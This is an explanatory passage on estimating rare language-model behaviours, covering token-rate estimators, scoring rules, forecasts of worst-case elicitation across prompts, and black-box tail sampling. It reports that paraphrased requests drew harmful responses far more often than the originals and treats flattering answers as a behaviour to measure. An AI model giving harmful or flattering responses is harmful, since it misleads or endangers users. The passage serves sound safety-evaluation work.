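Estimating rare events is a different problem when the output is one token rather than a long response. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often a small model ranks a given token as most likely when the input is random. The rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The final activation determines which token ranks highest, so a method can search among activations without generating any text. This differs from estimating how often a model's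 500-token responses are flattering, since no single activation determines whether such a response is flattering.

They re-evaluated two kinds of method from 2024. One uses importance sampling to search for inputs that make the model choose a given token. For the rarest tokens, it often finds none and estimates a rate of zero. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each of n observed activations into two parts and recombines the parts into n² artificial activations. It wrongly treats the two parts as independent and tends to overestimate the rarest rates.

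Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. A common score for an estimate r of a true rate R is

R/r − log(R/r) − 1

The score is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, 6.7 for one that is ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Earlier evaluations avoided infinite scores by adjusting the estimates using the true rates, which nobody has in practice. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

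They also introduced an estimator that copies promising candidates and drops the rest, as weighted ensemble sampling does, but works on activations. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat QLD in models with one and four layers and nearly tied with it in a two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it mostly overestimated.

### Rare responses and rare prompts

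A rate of one in 10,000 is an average over prompts, so it can be spread evenly across them or concentrated in a few that always produce the behavior. If 10,000 users each send a different random prompt, the chance of at least one case is 63% either way. But if the rate is concentrated, anyone who sends one of those few prompts gets the behavior every time, and resampling responses to other prompts will not reveal it.

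Jones and colleagues study rarity across prompts. They measure the elicitation probability of up to 1,000 test prompts and predict the highest one among tens of thousands of new prompts from the same source. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They find that for large n it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = C · n⁻ᵏ

C and k are fitted using the ten test prompts with the highest probabilities. In the table's invented example, the exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts.

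| Number of prompts | Typical highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or one in a million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% |

A developer who tested 1,000 such prompts once each would probably not see the behavior, but the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce it about once in 60 tries.

In tests on Claude models with 10,000 to 90,000 new prompts, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test prompts. Each forecast is based on only ten prompts, so it depends on which prompts are in the test set. Most of the experiments also used the probability of one chosen text or keyword in place of a behavior rate.

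Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response. They had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the estimates varied widely with the wording. For one request, the estimated probability in Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such gaps, but direct sampling confirmed that they were large. With 100 samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their worst paraphrases.

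They then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of prompts with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put paraphrases of the same request on both sides, so the new prompts resembled those used to make the predictions. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst prompt in that 30%, whereas the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues is meant to.

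A forecast of either kind needs a well-defined source of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) create an artificial one by using a separate model to turn random numbers into strings of tokens. They use greedy decoding, so whether the behavior appears depends only on the prompt. Their method keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, generates variations on them, and repeats. If each round keeps the top 10%, and 30% of the prompts after two rounds show the behavior, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

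The method needs only the target model's responses, not its logits, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4. With as few as 200 responses, it estimated how often models write excessively long answers. But the token strings don't have to resemble anything a person would type, and the estimates changed substantially depending on which model generated the strings. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimates to compare models on the same prompts, not to predict how often users will see the behavior.
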